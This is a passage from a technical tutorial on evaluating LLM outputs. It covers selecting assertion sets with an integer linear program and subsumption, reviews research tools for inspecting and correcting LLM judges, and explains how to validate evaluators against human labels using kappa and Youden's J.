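$$\min_{F' \subseteq F} |F'| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{coverage}(F') \ge \alpha, \quad \text{FFR}(F') \le \tau$$

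The ten product descriptions from earlier show how this works. Outputs 1 to 4 are bad and outputs 5 to 10 are good. The word count and positivity judge give the same results as before, and there are three new candidates:

| Assertion | Bad outputs it fails | Good outputs it fails | Coverage | FFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: at most 300 words | 1, 3 | none | 0.50 | 0 |
| P: positivity judge | 2, 3 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
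| Q: no quotation marks | 4 | 6, which gives a size as 12" | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| H: has Markdown subheadings | 1 | 7, which uses bold subheadings | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| T: enthusiastic tone judge | 2 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

With τ = 0.20, every assertion is acceptable individually. The set can wrongly fail only one of the six good outputs, since two would give an FFR of 0.33. With α = 0.75, it has to catch at least three of the four bad ones:

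| Set | Bad outputs caught | Coverage | FFR | Acceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1, 3 | 0.50 | 0 | No, coverage is too low |
| W and P | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.17 | Yes |
| W and Q | 1, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.17 | Yes |
| W and T | 1, 2, 3 | 0.75 | 0.17 | Yes |
| P and Q | 2, 3, 4 | 0.75 | 0.33 | No, FFR is too high |
| W, P and Q | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | No, FFR is too high |
| All five | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.00 | 0.67 | No, FFR is too high |

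No single assertion reaches a coverage of 0.75, so the smallest acceptable sets have two. Three pairs qualify, and the optimisation ranks them equally. W and Q would catch the invented quotation but let through the complaint about the strap, while W and P would do the opposite. A developer who knows which fault is worse should choose the pair. If α were 1, no set would qualify, and the developer would have to relax a limit or improve an assertion.

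Checking every combination by hand soon becomes impossible, since 50 candidates have about 10<sup>15</sup> possible subsets. SPADE instead writes the problem as an *integer linear program*, a set of linear conditions on variables that are each 0 or 1, and gives it to a standard solver. The main part takes a few lines with the Python library PuLP:

```python
from pulp import LpProblem, LpMinimize, LpVariable, lpSum

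def choose_set(fails, bad, good, alpha, tau):
    # fails[i][j] is 1 if assertion j fails output i, otherwise 0
    # bad and good list the output numbers with each human grade
    m = range(len(fails[0]))
    problem = LpProblem("assertions", LpMinimize)
    keep = [LpVariable(f"keep_{j}", cat="Binary") for j in m]
    caught = {i: LpVariable(f"caught_{i}", cat="Binary") for i in bad}
    wrong = {i: LpVariable(f"wrong_{i}", cat="Binary") for i in good}

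    problem += lpSum(keep)                      # use few assertions
    for i in bad:                               # caught by at least one
        problem += caught[i] <= lpSum(fails[i][j] * keep[j] for j in m)
    for i in good:                              # wrongly failed by any
        for j in m:
            problem += wrong[i] >= fails[i][j] * keep[j]
    problem += lpSum(caught.values()) >= alpha * len(bad)
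    problem += lpSum(wrong.values()) <= tau * len(good)

    if problem.solve() != 1:                    # no acceptable set
        return None
    return [j for j in m if keep[j].value() > 0.5]
```

The problem is NP-hard, so very large cases may take too long to solve, but SPADE's cases were small. The solver took less than a second for eight of the nine pipelines in the study and about 1.2 seconds for the fashion pipeline. A developer can force the set to include an essential assertion by requiring its `keep` variable to equal 1.

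### Subsumption: when the labels miss some failures

The optimisation only counts the failures an assertion catches among the graded outputs. If the five candidates also included the correct link detector described earlier, the optimisation would drop it, because none of the ten descriptions contains a link. The chosen assertions would then miss a link in any later description.

Shankar and colleagues use *subsumption* because they decided that collecting more labels for each candidate would take too much money and effort. One assertion subsumes another if it fails every output that the other would fail. The subsumed assertion is redundant, so it is safe to remove even if the graded outputs contain no relevant failures.

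In SPADE's pipeline for summarising lectures, for example, one assertion requires the heading "Central Thesis:", while another requires that heading and four more, including "Key Points:" and a glossary. The second subsumes the first, because any summary that fails the first also fails the second. The developer should still keep the simpler check if short lectures don't need a glossary, because the second would wrongly fail their summaries.

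The direction of subsumption is easy to confuse. The published version of the SPADE paper describes three checks for thanks in a code review. The first looks for "thank you", the second also accepts "thanks", and the third also accepts "grateful". The paper presents the third as subsuming the other two because it covers the most phrases. That is true if the checks forbid these phrases, but if they require them, the first check is the strictest and subsumes the others.

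SPADE estimates subsumption by putting all the assertion functions into one prompt and asking GPT-4 to list as many pairs as it can in which one assertion subsumes the other. A second request converts the list into a format that code can read. SPADE then uses the graded outputs to remove some of the incorrect pairs, because assertion A can't subsume assertion B if A passes any output that B fails.

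Two of the researchers checked the pairs GPT-4 listed. Its average precision was 0.82, ranging from 0.68 to 0.90 across the nine pipelines, so nearly one in five of the listed pairs was wrong. A wrong pair can make SPADE discard an assertion that would have caught something new. The researchers did not measure how many true pairs GPT-4 missed, because that would have meant checking tens of thousands of combinations. A missed pair does less harm, since it only leaves a duplicate in the set. Merging similar criteria before writing any code also helps avoid duplicates. *PROMPTEVALS* gives the example of one criterion that forbids ambiguity and another that requires unambiguous language.

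The version of SPADE that uses subsumption keeps the limits on coverage and FFR but changes what it minimises:

$$\min \; |F'| + |G|$$

G contains the candidates that SPADE leaves out even though nothing in F′ subsumes them. Leaving out the link detector therefore adds one point to the objective, the same as including it. This removes the reason to drop it, but the tie means the solver may still leave it out. Someone rebuilding the method can multiply |G| by a number slightly above 1, such as 1.01, so that the solver includes such assertions when the FFR limit allows it.

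A developer who has no graded outputs can keep every candidate assertion that no other candidate subsumes. This removes redundant assertions but not inaccurate ones, because the developer can't tell which assertions fail good outputs.

### Results on nine pipelines

Shankar and colleagues compared three ways of choosing assertions on nine pipelines, with α = 0.6 and τ = 0.25. The simplest method kept every candidate whose individual FFR was at most 25%. The other two were the optimisation with and without subsumption. These averages are calculated from the paper's results for each pipeline:

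| Method | Assertions kept | Share of candidates kept | Coverage | FFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual FFR limit | 26 | 0.56 | 0.997 | 0.32 |
| Optimisation, coverage only | 2 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| Optimisation with subsumption | 19 | 0.42 | 0.93 | 0.10 |

According to the paper's abstract, SPADE with subsumption produces 14% fewer assertions and 21% fewer false failures than the simplest method. Both figures are differences in percentage points. The average share of candidates kept fell from 56% to 42%, a relative reduction of about a quarter, and the average FFR fell from 32% to 10%, or by about two thirds. The simplest method exceeded the 25% limit on four of the nine pipelines, while both versions of the optimisation always met it.

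Lowering the FFR also lowered coverage. On the fashion pipeline, the simplest method's 67 assertions had a coverage of 0.97, while the 40 that SPADE selected using subsumption had a coverage of 0.62. The coverage-only version reached 0.60 with three assertions. The other 37 might catch failures that the examples don't contain, but the test can't show whether they do.

The paper reports that, for every pipeline, the set chosen with subsumption left out an acceptable assertion only if a selected one subsumed it, but this is inconsistent with its other results. If it were true, the smaller set would fail exactly the same outputs as the larger one, and its coverage and FFR would not change, yet they changed on six of the nine pipelines. Some of the discarded assertions must therefore have failed outputs that the remaining ones passed. The lower FFR must come from dropping assertions that made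 mistakes of their own, since removing true duplicates would not change it.

The examples also make the results less convincing. Each pipeline had about 75, of which an average of 34 were bad outputs. The researchers used ChatGPT to create the inputs for six pipelines and took those for two others from public datasets, then graded the outputs of all eight themselves. Only the fashion pipeline had grades from its own developer. The researchers also measured each set on the same outputs they had used to select it, which makes the selected sets look better than they would on new outputs.

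For example, in the pipeline that writes welcome emails for new customers, the coverage-only version chose a single assertion, which required at least one of five phrases such as "reach out" or "if you have any questions". It separated the 43 good emails from the 55 bad ones without a mistake, probably because of a pattern in those particular examples. A good email that ended with "drop us a line" instead would fail, and an email with the wrong product name would pass if it contained "reach out".

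### Choosing by criterion or as a set

EvalGen's choice of the best assertion per criterion and SPADE's choice of a whole set suit different situations:

| Situation | Suitable method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A person has approved a short list of distinct criteria | Best assertion per criterion | Every criterion keeps a check, even if the sample has no such failure |
| There are only 10 to 20 grades | Best assertion per criterion | With so few grades, some combination of many candidates will fit them by luck |
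| There are dozens of overlapping candidates and many grades | Optimisation with subsumption | It removes duplicates and limits the FFR of the whole set |
| The graded outputs contain every important kind of failure | Optimisation for coverage only | It produces the shortest set |

Most developers following these steps will have a short, reviewed list and few grades, so it makes sense to start by choosing assertions criterion by criterion. If the FFR of the whole set is then too high, they can count, for each assertion, the bad outputs that only it catches and the good outputs that only it fails.

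In the example with five assertions, H and T are the first to remove. W catches the bad output that H fails, and P catches the one that T fails. H and T also each fail a good output that every other assertion passes. The remaining three assertions catch all four bad outputs but still have an FFR of 0.33.

The developer could drop Q to meet the limit, but repairing it would be better. If Q ignored inch marks, W, P and Q together would have a coverage of 1 and an FFR of 0.17, which no selection from the original five can match. Optimisation only selects from existing assertions, so it helps to read the false failures before discarding the assertion that caused them.

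## Interfaces for inspecting and correcting a judge

Developers can rarely spot a judge's mistakes by reading its prompt, so to correct them, they need to see what led to a verdict and have some way to change later verdicts. EvalGen's report card shows where the judge's verdicts disagree with human grades, but not why.

The six research tools below let people see or change more. All the results come from the groups that built the tools. EvalLM's accuracy figure comes from a test its designers ran later, when they evaluated Evalet.

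| Tool | Input from the person | What the judge returns | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalLM (2023) | Criteria, and two prompts to compare | A score and explanation for each criterion | Picked the response people preferred in 75.5% of pairs |
| EvaluLLM (2024) | A prompt, several models and free-text criteria | The better output in each pair, with a reason | Interviews with eight practitioners |
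| EvalAssist (2025) | Outputs, a criterion and the expected results | A chosen option or a ranking, an explanation and a warning about order effects | 15 practitioners, 131 evaluations |
| Evalet (2026) | Criteria, and corrections to individual labels | Labelled passages, each rated good or bad | Ten practitioners found 3.4 judge problems each, against 2.3 with whole-output scores; 80.1% accuracy on pairs |
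| iRULER (2026) | A rubric | A level for each criterion, reasons and suggested rewrites | 36 people wrote rubrics; a model scored those made with iRULER about seven points higher out of 100 |
| Attune (2026) | A task description, then corrections to scores, rules or criteria | Scores, criteria and rules for a whole set | More accurate than an optimised prompt on three datasets; eight experts rated it 4 out of 5 |

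### Writing a criterion and trying it out

EvalLM, the early tool, compares two prompts on the user's criteria. When its designers reused the judging prompt in the later test, the judge reasoned about the whole output, scored it from 1 to 5 on each criterion and then listed the relevant passages. *Human-Centered Design Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Pan, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) reports that EvalLM's users often thought of new criteria while evaluating.

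Pan and colleagues studied EvaluLLM, a tool for choosing between models. The user enters a prompt, selects several models and describes a good output in free text. A judge compares the models' outputs in pairs, and the tool ranks the models by how many comparisons they win. To check the judge, the user picks the best output for an input without seeing which model wrote which. The tool reports how often the judge made the same choice.

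Eight data scientists and engineers, who had all recently evaluated language models, used EvaluLLM to find the best model for writing news headlines. They liked being free to write criteria in a text box but wanted templates to start from. One struggled because the tool required criteria before it showed any outputs. Others typed a whole grading procedure into the box, which was meant only for criteria.

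Participants also wanted results for each criterion, since a single win rate hides trade-offs, such as a model that writes accurate but dull headlines. They wanted the agreement figure to update as they graded, and one said, "Tell me when to quit." Another noticed that the same model's output always seemed to come first and asked whether the system ever switched the order. These interviews are useful for designing such tools, but they don't show whether EvaluLLM's judge chose good headlines.

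### Grading one output or comparing two

EvalAssist, a later tool from the same company, IBM, offers two ways of judging. In *direct assessment*, the judge grades one output by choosing from options the user defines, such as "yes" and "no". In *pairwise comparison*, it picks the better of two outputs, and the tool ranks a batch by the share of comparisons each output wins.

*EvalAssist* (Ashktorab, Daly and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that lets users paste in outputs from any pipeline and enter the result they expect for each one. The judge writes an assessment and then chooses an option, and the tool shows the user a shortened version of the assessment as the explanation. It also repeats each judgement with the options or outputs in a different order and flags verdicts that change. When the criterion seems to work, the user can export it and run it on a full dataset. According to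 the paper, the tool had more than 700 users inside IBM by 2025.

Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2025) studied 15 IBM practitioners in a longer paper with the same main title. Each practitioner wrote criteria for judging whether a summary was good, whether an office party invitation was inclusive, and whether a chatbot's answer was faithful to a company document. They did each kind of task once with direct assessment and once with pairwise comparison, and stopped when they were satisfied with the criterion.

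Seven participants preferred direct assessment, four preferred pairwise comparison and four said it depended on the task. Those who chose direct assessment felt they had more control and could see what was wrong with each output. One pointed out that a ranking always has a winner, even if every output is bad. Those who chose pairwise comparison found it easier to write one sentence than to define a scale, especially for a criterion as vague as whether a summary is good.

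A developer who needs a pass or fail for every output should usually start with direct assessment, because a ranking doesn't show which outputs are acceptable. The number of verdicts also grows faster with pairwise comparison. Judging 100 product descriptions directly takes 100 verdicts, while comparing every pair takes 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950. Checking for order effects doubles both numbers.

Participants revised their criteria more in direct assessment than in pairwise comparison. They ran 131 evaluations in total, averaging 0.72 more per task in direct assessment (about 1.8 runs, compared with 1.1 for pairwise), so most people accepted their first pairwise criterion. They also rated the explanations as less helpful in pairwise mode, where they took more effort to find, and users who don't read the explanations have little to prompt them to revise.

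In direct assessment, the most common change was to make the criterion more specific (37% of changes), followed by switching to a different judge model (18%). Being specific can help, as when one participant began with a general request for an inclusive email and then added that it should say "holiday" and "festive" instead of naming one culture's celebration. But some participants fitted the criterion to the one example they were looking at. One required a summary to describe a dress worn by the actress Vivien Leigh, with its price and date, a criterion that summaries of any other article would fail. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing users outputs for several different inputs while they write criteria.

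People also interpret the same instruction in incompatible ways, as EvalGen's participants did with hashtags. Some thought an inclusive invitation had to mention every culture's holidays, while others thought it could mention none. One participant checked whether the gift exchange stayed within a $40 budget.

Some users changed their expected results to match the judge's, often after reading its explanation. This may be reasonable, as when one participant found that the judge had spotted errors in a hasty assessment. But it also raises agreement without any change to the judge. If a user and a judge agree on six outputs out of ten and the user then switches to the judge's answer on two more, agreement rises to eight out of ten, whether or not the user was right to switch. Developers could check these changes later if the interface saved the original answers and asked for a reason whenever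 someone changed one.

### Showing which passages led to a verdict

When a judge gives a score of 3 out of 5 and a paragraph of explanation, the developer still has to work out which sentences lowered the score. In Evalet, from the group behind EvalLM, the judge extracts the passages relevant to each criterion, gives each a short label for its *function*, meaning the role it plays in the text, and rates it positive or negative. Two differently worded passages can have the same function. The output's score is the share of its functions rated positive.

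In an example from *EVALET* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a developer checks advertisements for their emotional effect. The judge marks "Transform your vision, transform your life!" and the sentence after it as exclamatory language that tries to force an emotional response, and rates it negatively. Evalet also maps the functions from all the advertisements, placing similar ones close together. The developer finds two metaphors on the map with opposite ratings, "Illuminate your next chapter" and "Calm is just a drop away!", and realises that the criterion doesn't explain how to judge wordplay.

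The developer can correct the judge by saving a function as a positive example, a negative example or something to ignore. Evalet adds these examples to the judge's prompt for the next run. The map then shows whether new functions near a saved example received the same rating.

Kim and colleagues tested this display with ten people who had worked on projects using language models. Each spent 15 minutes looking for problems in one set of 100 outputs with Evalet, and 15 minutes on another set with a version that showed only whole-output scores and explanations. The whole-output explanations summarized the same passage-level judgements, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the display.

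Participants listed an average of 3.4 problems with the judge when using Evalet, compared with 2.3 when using the whole-output version (p = 0.04). Evalet let them compare short passages across outputs, which made inconsistent ratings easier to see. In the whole-output version, some participants accepted a score of 100% after glancing at the summary, and others ignored the judge and read the outputs themselves.

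The problems were cases where participants disagreed with the judge or found it inconsistent, and the researchers had no independent answer key to check them against. Participants listed fewer problems in the outputs themselves with Evalet (2.7 against 3.6), though the difference could be due to chance. Some said they lost sight of the overall structure when reading passage by passage.

Finding a problem did not always make it easier to fix. The researchers asked participants to correct two known faults in the judge and measured how well the corrections worked on new examples. For advertisements, corrections made with Evalet succeeded 77% of the time, against 73% with the whole-output version. For horror stories, they succeeded only 25% of the time, against 38%. Each figure comes from five people. Evalet made users save the whole passage that the judge had extracted, even when only one phrase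 was at fault, so the judge may have generalized wrongly from the rest. An interface should let users trim a passage before saving it as an example.

Splitting an output into passages could also make the overall verdict worse, so Kim and colleagues compared Evalet's scores with those from EvalLM's judging prompt, using the same model for both. On pairs of responses with a known human preference, Evalet scored the preferred response higher in 80.1% of cases and the EvalLM prompt did so in 75.5%. On the subset of difficult chat questions, Evalet got 55.9% and the EvalLM prompt 52.9%, both barely better than chance. Some of Evalet's lead may come from its finer scale, since scores from 1 to 5 often tie.

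Evalet's score gives every function equal weight, so one dangerous instruction counts the same as one clumsy phrase. The judge can also misread a passage out of context. When assessing an answer about how to stab a balloon, it marked several harmless sentences as harmful. The display also can't show what the judge overlooked. In a test on passages in which people had marked the errors, Evalet found 90% of the marked sentences, but about 40% of the sentences it picked out had no marked error. A developer should therefore read a few complete outputs as well as the highlights.

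### Getting feedback on the rubric itself

When a judge's explanation makes sense but its verdict is wrong, the rubric may be at fault. The writing tool iRULER (Bai, Muller and colleagues, 2026) includes a screen for improving rubrics. The user enters criteria, describes three to six levels of quality for each, and sets the weights. A judge then grades the rubric against a *rubric-of-rubrics*, which covers whether the criteria suit the task, the levels are distinct and the descriptions are clear.

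The user can click on the level their rubric received to see why it earned that level, or on another level to see why it did not. They can also request an example of how to reach a higher level and replace their rubric with it in one click. The same controls work when the user applies the finished rubric to a piece of writing. A developer building a judge of product descriptions could use them to ask why the judge gave a 3 for tone instead of the expected 4, and find out whether the judge had misread the description or the rubric had never defined a 4.

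For a rubric with *L* levels, iRULER calculates an overall score from each criterion's weight *w* (as a percentage) and level *s*:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{L}$$

With weights of 25, 20, 30 and 25 and levels of 3, 2, 3 and 3 out of 5, the score is 56. The lowest level is 1, so the worst possible output on a five-level rubric scores 20, not 0, and any pass mark should account for that.

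Bai and colleagues had 36 people each write two rubrics from scratch, one for social media advertisements and one for student speeches. A third used iRULER, a third saw the same scores without the explanations, and a third received general comments. Everyone could get suggestions from a model, but the last two groups had to ask for them in a chat. The finished rubrics scored 86.3 out of 100 with iRULER, 79.7 with scores but no explanations, and 78.4 with general comments.

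The test favours iRULER because the judge scores rubrics using the same rubric-of-rubrics that guided iRULER's users. A user could accept a rubric that a model had written to reach a higher level, and a model would then rate it at that level. The gap in scores is also fairly small. If the three criteria have equal weight, moving up one of the four levels on one criterion adds 8.3 points.

Two English tutors checked the judge's scores, but only for essays from a separate experiment. Their total scores agreed closely with the judge's (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). That is encouraging for essays, but it doesn't show that the model can recognise a good rubric. A developer also needs to know whether a judge using the better-scoring rubrics would grade more like a person, and the study didn't test this.

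A smaller study with six people suggests that a more reliable way to improve a rubric is to try it on a text straight away and then revise it. Participants revised their rubrics an average of 1.9 times. One saw no problem with their rubric until the judge used it and corrected grammar under "organisation", so they narrowed that criterion to structure. Some found it tiring to assess the rubric and the writing in the same session, so it may help to do these separately.

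### Scores from comparisons

Rewriting a judge's prompt to fix one score can change many others. Twelve practitioners ran into this when they used a chat tool that rewrote a scoring prompt after each comment and then rescored everything. One wanted a local change but saw scores change across the whole set. Another got a different distribution of scores from the same prompt. In response, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built Attune, which they describe in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026). The team includes several of EvalGen's creators.

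Attune gives each record in a set, such as a patient's notes or a student's essay, a whole-number score. It does so in four steps:

1. *Compare pairs.* GPT-4.1 compares two records and says which should score higher, or calls a tie, and lists its reasons. Attune selects pairs at random but makes sure that a chain of comparisons connects every record to every other.
2. *Find criteria.* The model merges the reasons into a list of criteria, each with a yes-or-no or numerical value. For patients, these might include "unresponsive" and the time it takes for blood to return to the skin. The model then checks every record against every criterion.
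3. *Assign scores.* An integer linear program, the method SPADE uses to choose assertions, finds the scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible.
4. *Describe the scores as rules.* Attune looks for combinations of criteria that are common at one score and rare at the others, such as slow blood return together with an altered mental state.

The cost depends on the number of comparisons, and the paper gives two different figures for it. It describes the target as 25% of all pairs, but its formula, n(n + 1)/4, gives about half of them. For 500 records, the description implies roughly 31,000 comparisons and the formula 62,600. The source code is public, so a developer can check which figure it uses before running it.

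In the third step, each comparison has a variable *v* that is 1 if the scores contradict it and 0 if they don't. The program minimises the total of these variables, with ties counting double:

$$\min \sum_j w_j v_j$$

If the judge preferred record A to record B in comparison *j*, their scores must satisfy:

$$s_A - s_B \ge 1 - M v_j$$

Here *M* is the number of points on the scale. When *v* is 0, A must score at least one point more than B. When *v* is 1, any two scores on the scale satisfy the condition, but this counts as one contradiction. Similarly, a tie requires equal scores unless *v* is 1.

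The program has to allow contradictions because the comparisons may not fit together. Suppose a judge prefers product description A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores can satisfy all three. On a scale from 1 to 3, three sets of scores contradict only one comparison, and the program may return any of them. If it returns the one in the middle column and the developer then corrects C to 3, only one equally good solution remains:

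| Description | First scores | Scores after correcting C to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

Correcting one score has changed the other two. Attune spreads corrections this way to records the user hasn't looked at, and it works well only if the model's comparisons are mostly right.

The method also tends to make the score groups similar in size. Giving two records the same score conflicts with any judgement that one is better, and there are fewest such pairs when the records are spread evenly over the scale. Counting ties double reduces this effect, but only if the judge calls many ties. Four models that Chopra and colleagues tested called ties between 5% and 23% of the time. A developer using a pass/fail scale might therefore find that Attune fails about half the outputs, however good they are, and would need to set a target distribution to correct this.

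### What a correction can and cannot guarantee

Attune's users can drag a record to a new score, limit it to a range, edit a rule, set a target distribution or describe a change in a chat. The chat assistant turns the request into a plan made up of the other actions, which the user approves before it takes effect. Corrections to individual scores and rules become *hard constraints*, which the program must satisfy even if they contradict every comparison. A target distribution is a *soft constraint*, which the program can miss with a penalty.

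A hard constraint guarantees only the score of the record it applies to. Similar records may not follow, and if they do, the change may be wrong. In the paper's example, a clinician raises the score of a patient with breathing trouble from 1 to 3, and the scores of two more patients with breathing trouble rise as well. If the comparisons had linked the patient to others for the wrong reason, the wrong scores would have changed.

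Rules carry another risk because they depend on how the model interprets each record. If a user gives every unresponsive patient a 4 and the model has wrongly marked one as unresponsive, Attune will apply the 4 to that patient too.

To see how well corrections generalise, Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with GEPA, a program that improves a prompt by having a model study its mistakes. They gave both the same kinds of feedback on 86 simulated disaster patients, 500 student essays and 500 products that a shop might show for a search. Accuracy is the share of scores that exactly match the experts':

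| Feedback | Patients (1–4): Attune / prompt | Essays (1–6): Attune / prompt | Products (0–2): Attune / prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 / 0.36 | 0.18 / 0.12 | 0.56 / 0.54 |
| One example of each score | 0.63 / 0.46 | 0.43 / 0.31 | 0.57 / 0.54 |
| The experts' score distribution | 0.58 / 0.44 | 0.61 / 0.46 | 0.64 / 0.52 |
| Written scoring rules | 0.86 / 0.78 | 0.58 / 0.41 | 0.62 / 0.56 |
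| *Always giving the most common score* | *0.38* | *0.52* | *0.46* |

The first row of results uses a handwritten prompt, and the next three use prompts that GEPA optimised. The last row is calculated from the score distributions in the paper.

Attune did better than the prompt in every test. But experts gave 52% of the essays a 4, so a program that always answered 4 would have beaten Attune on essays when it had no feedback or was given examples (last row). Attune tends to spread scores evenly, which may explain why its accuracy on essays was so low without help and why giving it the correct distribution helped so much.

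A few corrections may improve a judge very little. On the patient data, four examples raised Attune's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.63, which is about three more patients out of 86. Chopra and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the four corrected patients from the calculation. If they included them, those patients alone could account for much of the gain. On the essays, six corrected records out of 500 could add at most 1.2 percentage points, so most of the 25-point improvement must have come from other essays.

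Written rules were the most effective feedback for patients, raising accuracy to 0.86. The researchers translated the published scoring rules into Attune's criteria by hand, so some of that result may reflect their skill. The result still suggests that developers who can state a rule should do so rather than relying on the system to infer it from examples.

All these tests scored a fixed set of records. A live pipeline produces new outputs every day, and each would need new comparisons or have to be judged using the existing rules. Chopra and colleagues leave to future work the question of how well the criteria and rules generalise.

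### What eight experts did with Attune

Chopra and colleagues also watched eight people use Attune for 35 to 40 minutes each. The participants included an emergency surgeon, a property lawyer and three teaching assistants, and each scored records from their own field. On average, they rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control 4.0 out of 5.

The display helped users question the scores. One teaching assistant clicked on a criterion and saw that essays about the harm computers do were getting a 7, while those about their benefits were getting an 8. This possible bias would be hard to notice by reading one explanation at a time. A surgeon added the patient's age as a criterion because losing blood is more dangerous for a child.

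The study did not measure accuracy, so a high rating does not show that the scores were accurate. The teaching assistants used a 10-point scale, but they worked with the same collection of essays on which Attune's unaided scores had matched the experts' only 18% of the time. People may rate a tool highly because it is clear and does what they ask, and Attune always applies a direct correction.

Attune lets users mark records with their own scores and track accuracy on them, and participants marked three to eight each. A set this small gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. Even if a system gets five out of five randomly chosen records right, its true accuracy could be as low as 55% at 95% confidence. If the user also fixes the scores of those records, accuracy on them will be 100% however the rest are scored, so checking needs a separate sample here too.

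Participants typically added or deleted one or two criteria in an early check and rarely went back to them afterward. This seems to conflict with the criteria drift in the EvalGen study. One possible reason is that Attune had already compared many records before it showed any criteria, so the list may have covered faults that EvalGen's users had to discover for themselves. Another is that, during the session, participants saw no new records that might have given them a reason to change the list.

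Attune's design may have discouraged changes too. Users could add or delete a criterion but not edit its definition, so several deleted one and added it again in different words. Users also had quicker ways to change a score than adding a criterion, which has no effect on the scores until a rule refers to it, because the scores depend on the original comparisons and the user's constraints.

People may also have accepted the list because it looked complete. Some added their own criterion, saw that it was false for every record, and took this as a sign that Attune had missed nothing, though it showed only that the model had not found that one feature in any record.

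Participants may have kept changing their standards through other parts of the interface. One asked the assistant to give more weight to an essay's reasoning and less to its number of examples, which changes what counts as a good essay without changing the list of criteria. To find out whether the criteria had settled, a study would have to give participants a new batch of records and an easy way to edit the definitions.

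## Checking evaluators against human labels

Once the criteria and assertions look right, the developer needs to measure how often the evaluator matches human grades on outputs that weren't used to build it. This requires new grades, because the developer has already used the existing ones to write criteria, choose assertions and correct the judge.

### The procedure in order

These steps use the product-description pipeline as the example:

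1. Fix the prompt, the model and the criteria, then draw a random sample of the outputs the evaluator will have to grade. From 10,000 descriptions, a developer might draw 300.
2. Split the sample at random before anyone reads it. For example, put 100 descriptions aside for tuning and 200 for the test.
3. Have people label the test outputs without seeing the evaluator's verdicts. They should label the whole output and, where a criterion needs human judgement, that criterion too.
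4. Run the finished evaluator on the test outputs and count the results in a confusion matrix, once for each criterion and once for the whole set.
5. Report coverage and the false failure rate (FFR) with the counts behind them and a confidence interval for each.

Hiding the evaluator's verdicts matters because people adjust to them, as some EvalAssist users did. Tiwari avoided this by hiding the judges' scores from the nine human raters.

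Test outputs provide a fair test of an evaluator only if nobody has used them to change it. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compares even informal tuning, such as reading the disagreements and tweaking the prompt, to p-hacking. Arawjo, who also co-wrote the EvalGen paper, notes that tools for building judges rarely separate tuning data from test data. A developer who changes the evaluator after seeing its mistakes on the test outputs needs fresh labels for the next test.

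Checking each criterion catches different problems from checking the whole set. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) validates the final labels of a judging system that combines several decisions, because the combined result could be wrong even if most of the decisions are right. For example, several assertions that each wrongly fail a few outputs can together fail many.

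### Why raw agreement misleads

A confusion matrix counts how often each human label goes with each verdict. Shankar and colleagues published only rates for their comparison with SPADE, but the counts for EvalGen's assertions follow from them. This table for the medical summaries assumes six false failures, though five is also possible:

| Medical summaries | Evaluator fails | Evaluator passes | Total |
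|---|---|---|---|
| People call it bad | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| People call it good | 6 | 51 | 57 |
| Total | 15 | 69 | 84 |

The product descriptions give this table:

| Product descriptions | Evaluator fails | Evaluator passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People call it bad | 36 | 13 | 49 |
| People call it good | 20 | 31 | 51 |
| Total | 56 | 44 | 100 |

On the medical task, the assertions match the human labels on 60 of the 84 outputs (9 bad and 51 good), or 71%. An evaluator that passed everything would match on the 57 good ones, or 68%. By raw agreement, then, the assertions are only three outputs better than no check at all, and the figure doesn't show that they passed 18 of the 27 bad summaries.

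*Cohen's kappa* adjusts for agreement that would happen by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected when the verdicts have no connection to the labels, then:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For the medical task, people call 27/84 of the outputs bad and the assertions fail 15/84, so chance alone would produce this much agreement:

$$p_e = \frac{27}{84} \times \frac{15}{84} + \frac{57}{84} \times \frac{69}{84} \approx 0.615$$

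Kappa is then (0.714 − 0.615) / (1 − 0.615) ≈ 0.26. With five false failures instead of six, it would be 0.28. For the product task, observed agreement is 0.67 and chance agreement is 0.499, so kappa is 0.34. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common convention, values from 0.41 are "moderate" and values from 0.61 are "substantial", so agreement on both sets is below moderate.

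Agreement rates become more misleading as bad outputs become rarer. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested models as checkers of BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs for testing grammar, in which 5.5% of the pairs were faulty. The models agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of pairs but found only 9% to 20% of the faulty ones. A checker that flagged nothing would also have agreed on 94.5%. A single human agreed with the majority on only 87% of pairs but found 47% of the faulty ones.

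A sample with many bad outputs can instead hide a judge's errors on good ones. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)* suggests a labelled set with about 10 passes and 20 failures, and a target such as 85% agreement. A judge that caught all 20 failures but wrongly failed four of the ten good outputs would agree with the human labels on 26 of 30, or 87%, and meet the target. If 90% of the outputs in live use were good, the same judge would agree with people only 64% of the time, because it would fail 40% of the good outputs.

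Kappa also depends on the mix of good and bad outputs. If the product assertions kept the same coverage and FFR but only 5% of descriptions were bad, kappa would fall from 0.34 to about 0.08. Coverage and the FFR don't have this problem, and neither does the difference between them, known as *Youden's J*:

$$J = \text{coverage} - \text{FFR}$$

J is 0 for an evaluator that fails good and bad outputs equally often, and 1 for a perfect evaluator. It is 0.34 for the product assertions and about 0.23 for the medical ones. A developer comparing evaluators on samples with different failure rates should therefore compare J, or compare coverage and the FFR separately.

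### The right verdict for the wrong reason

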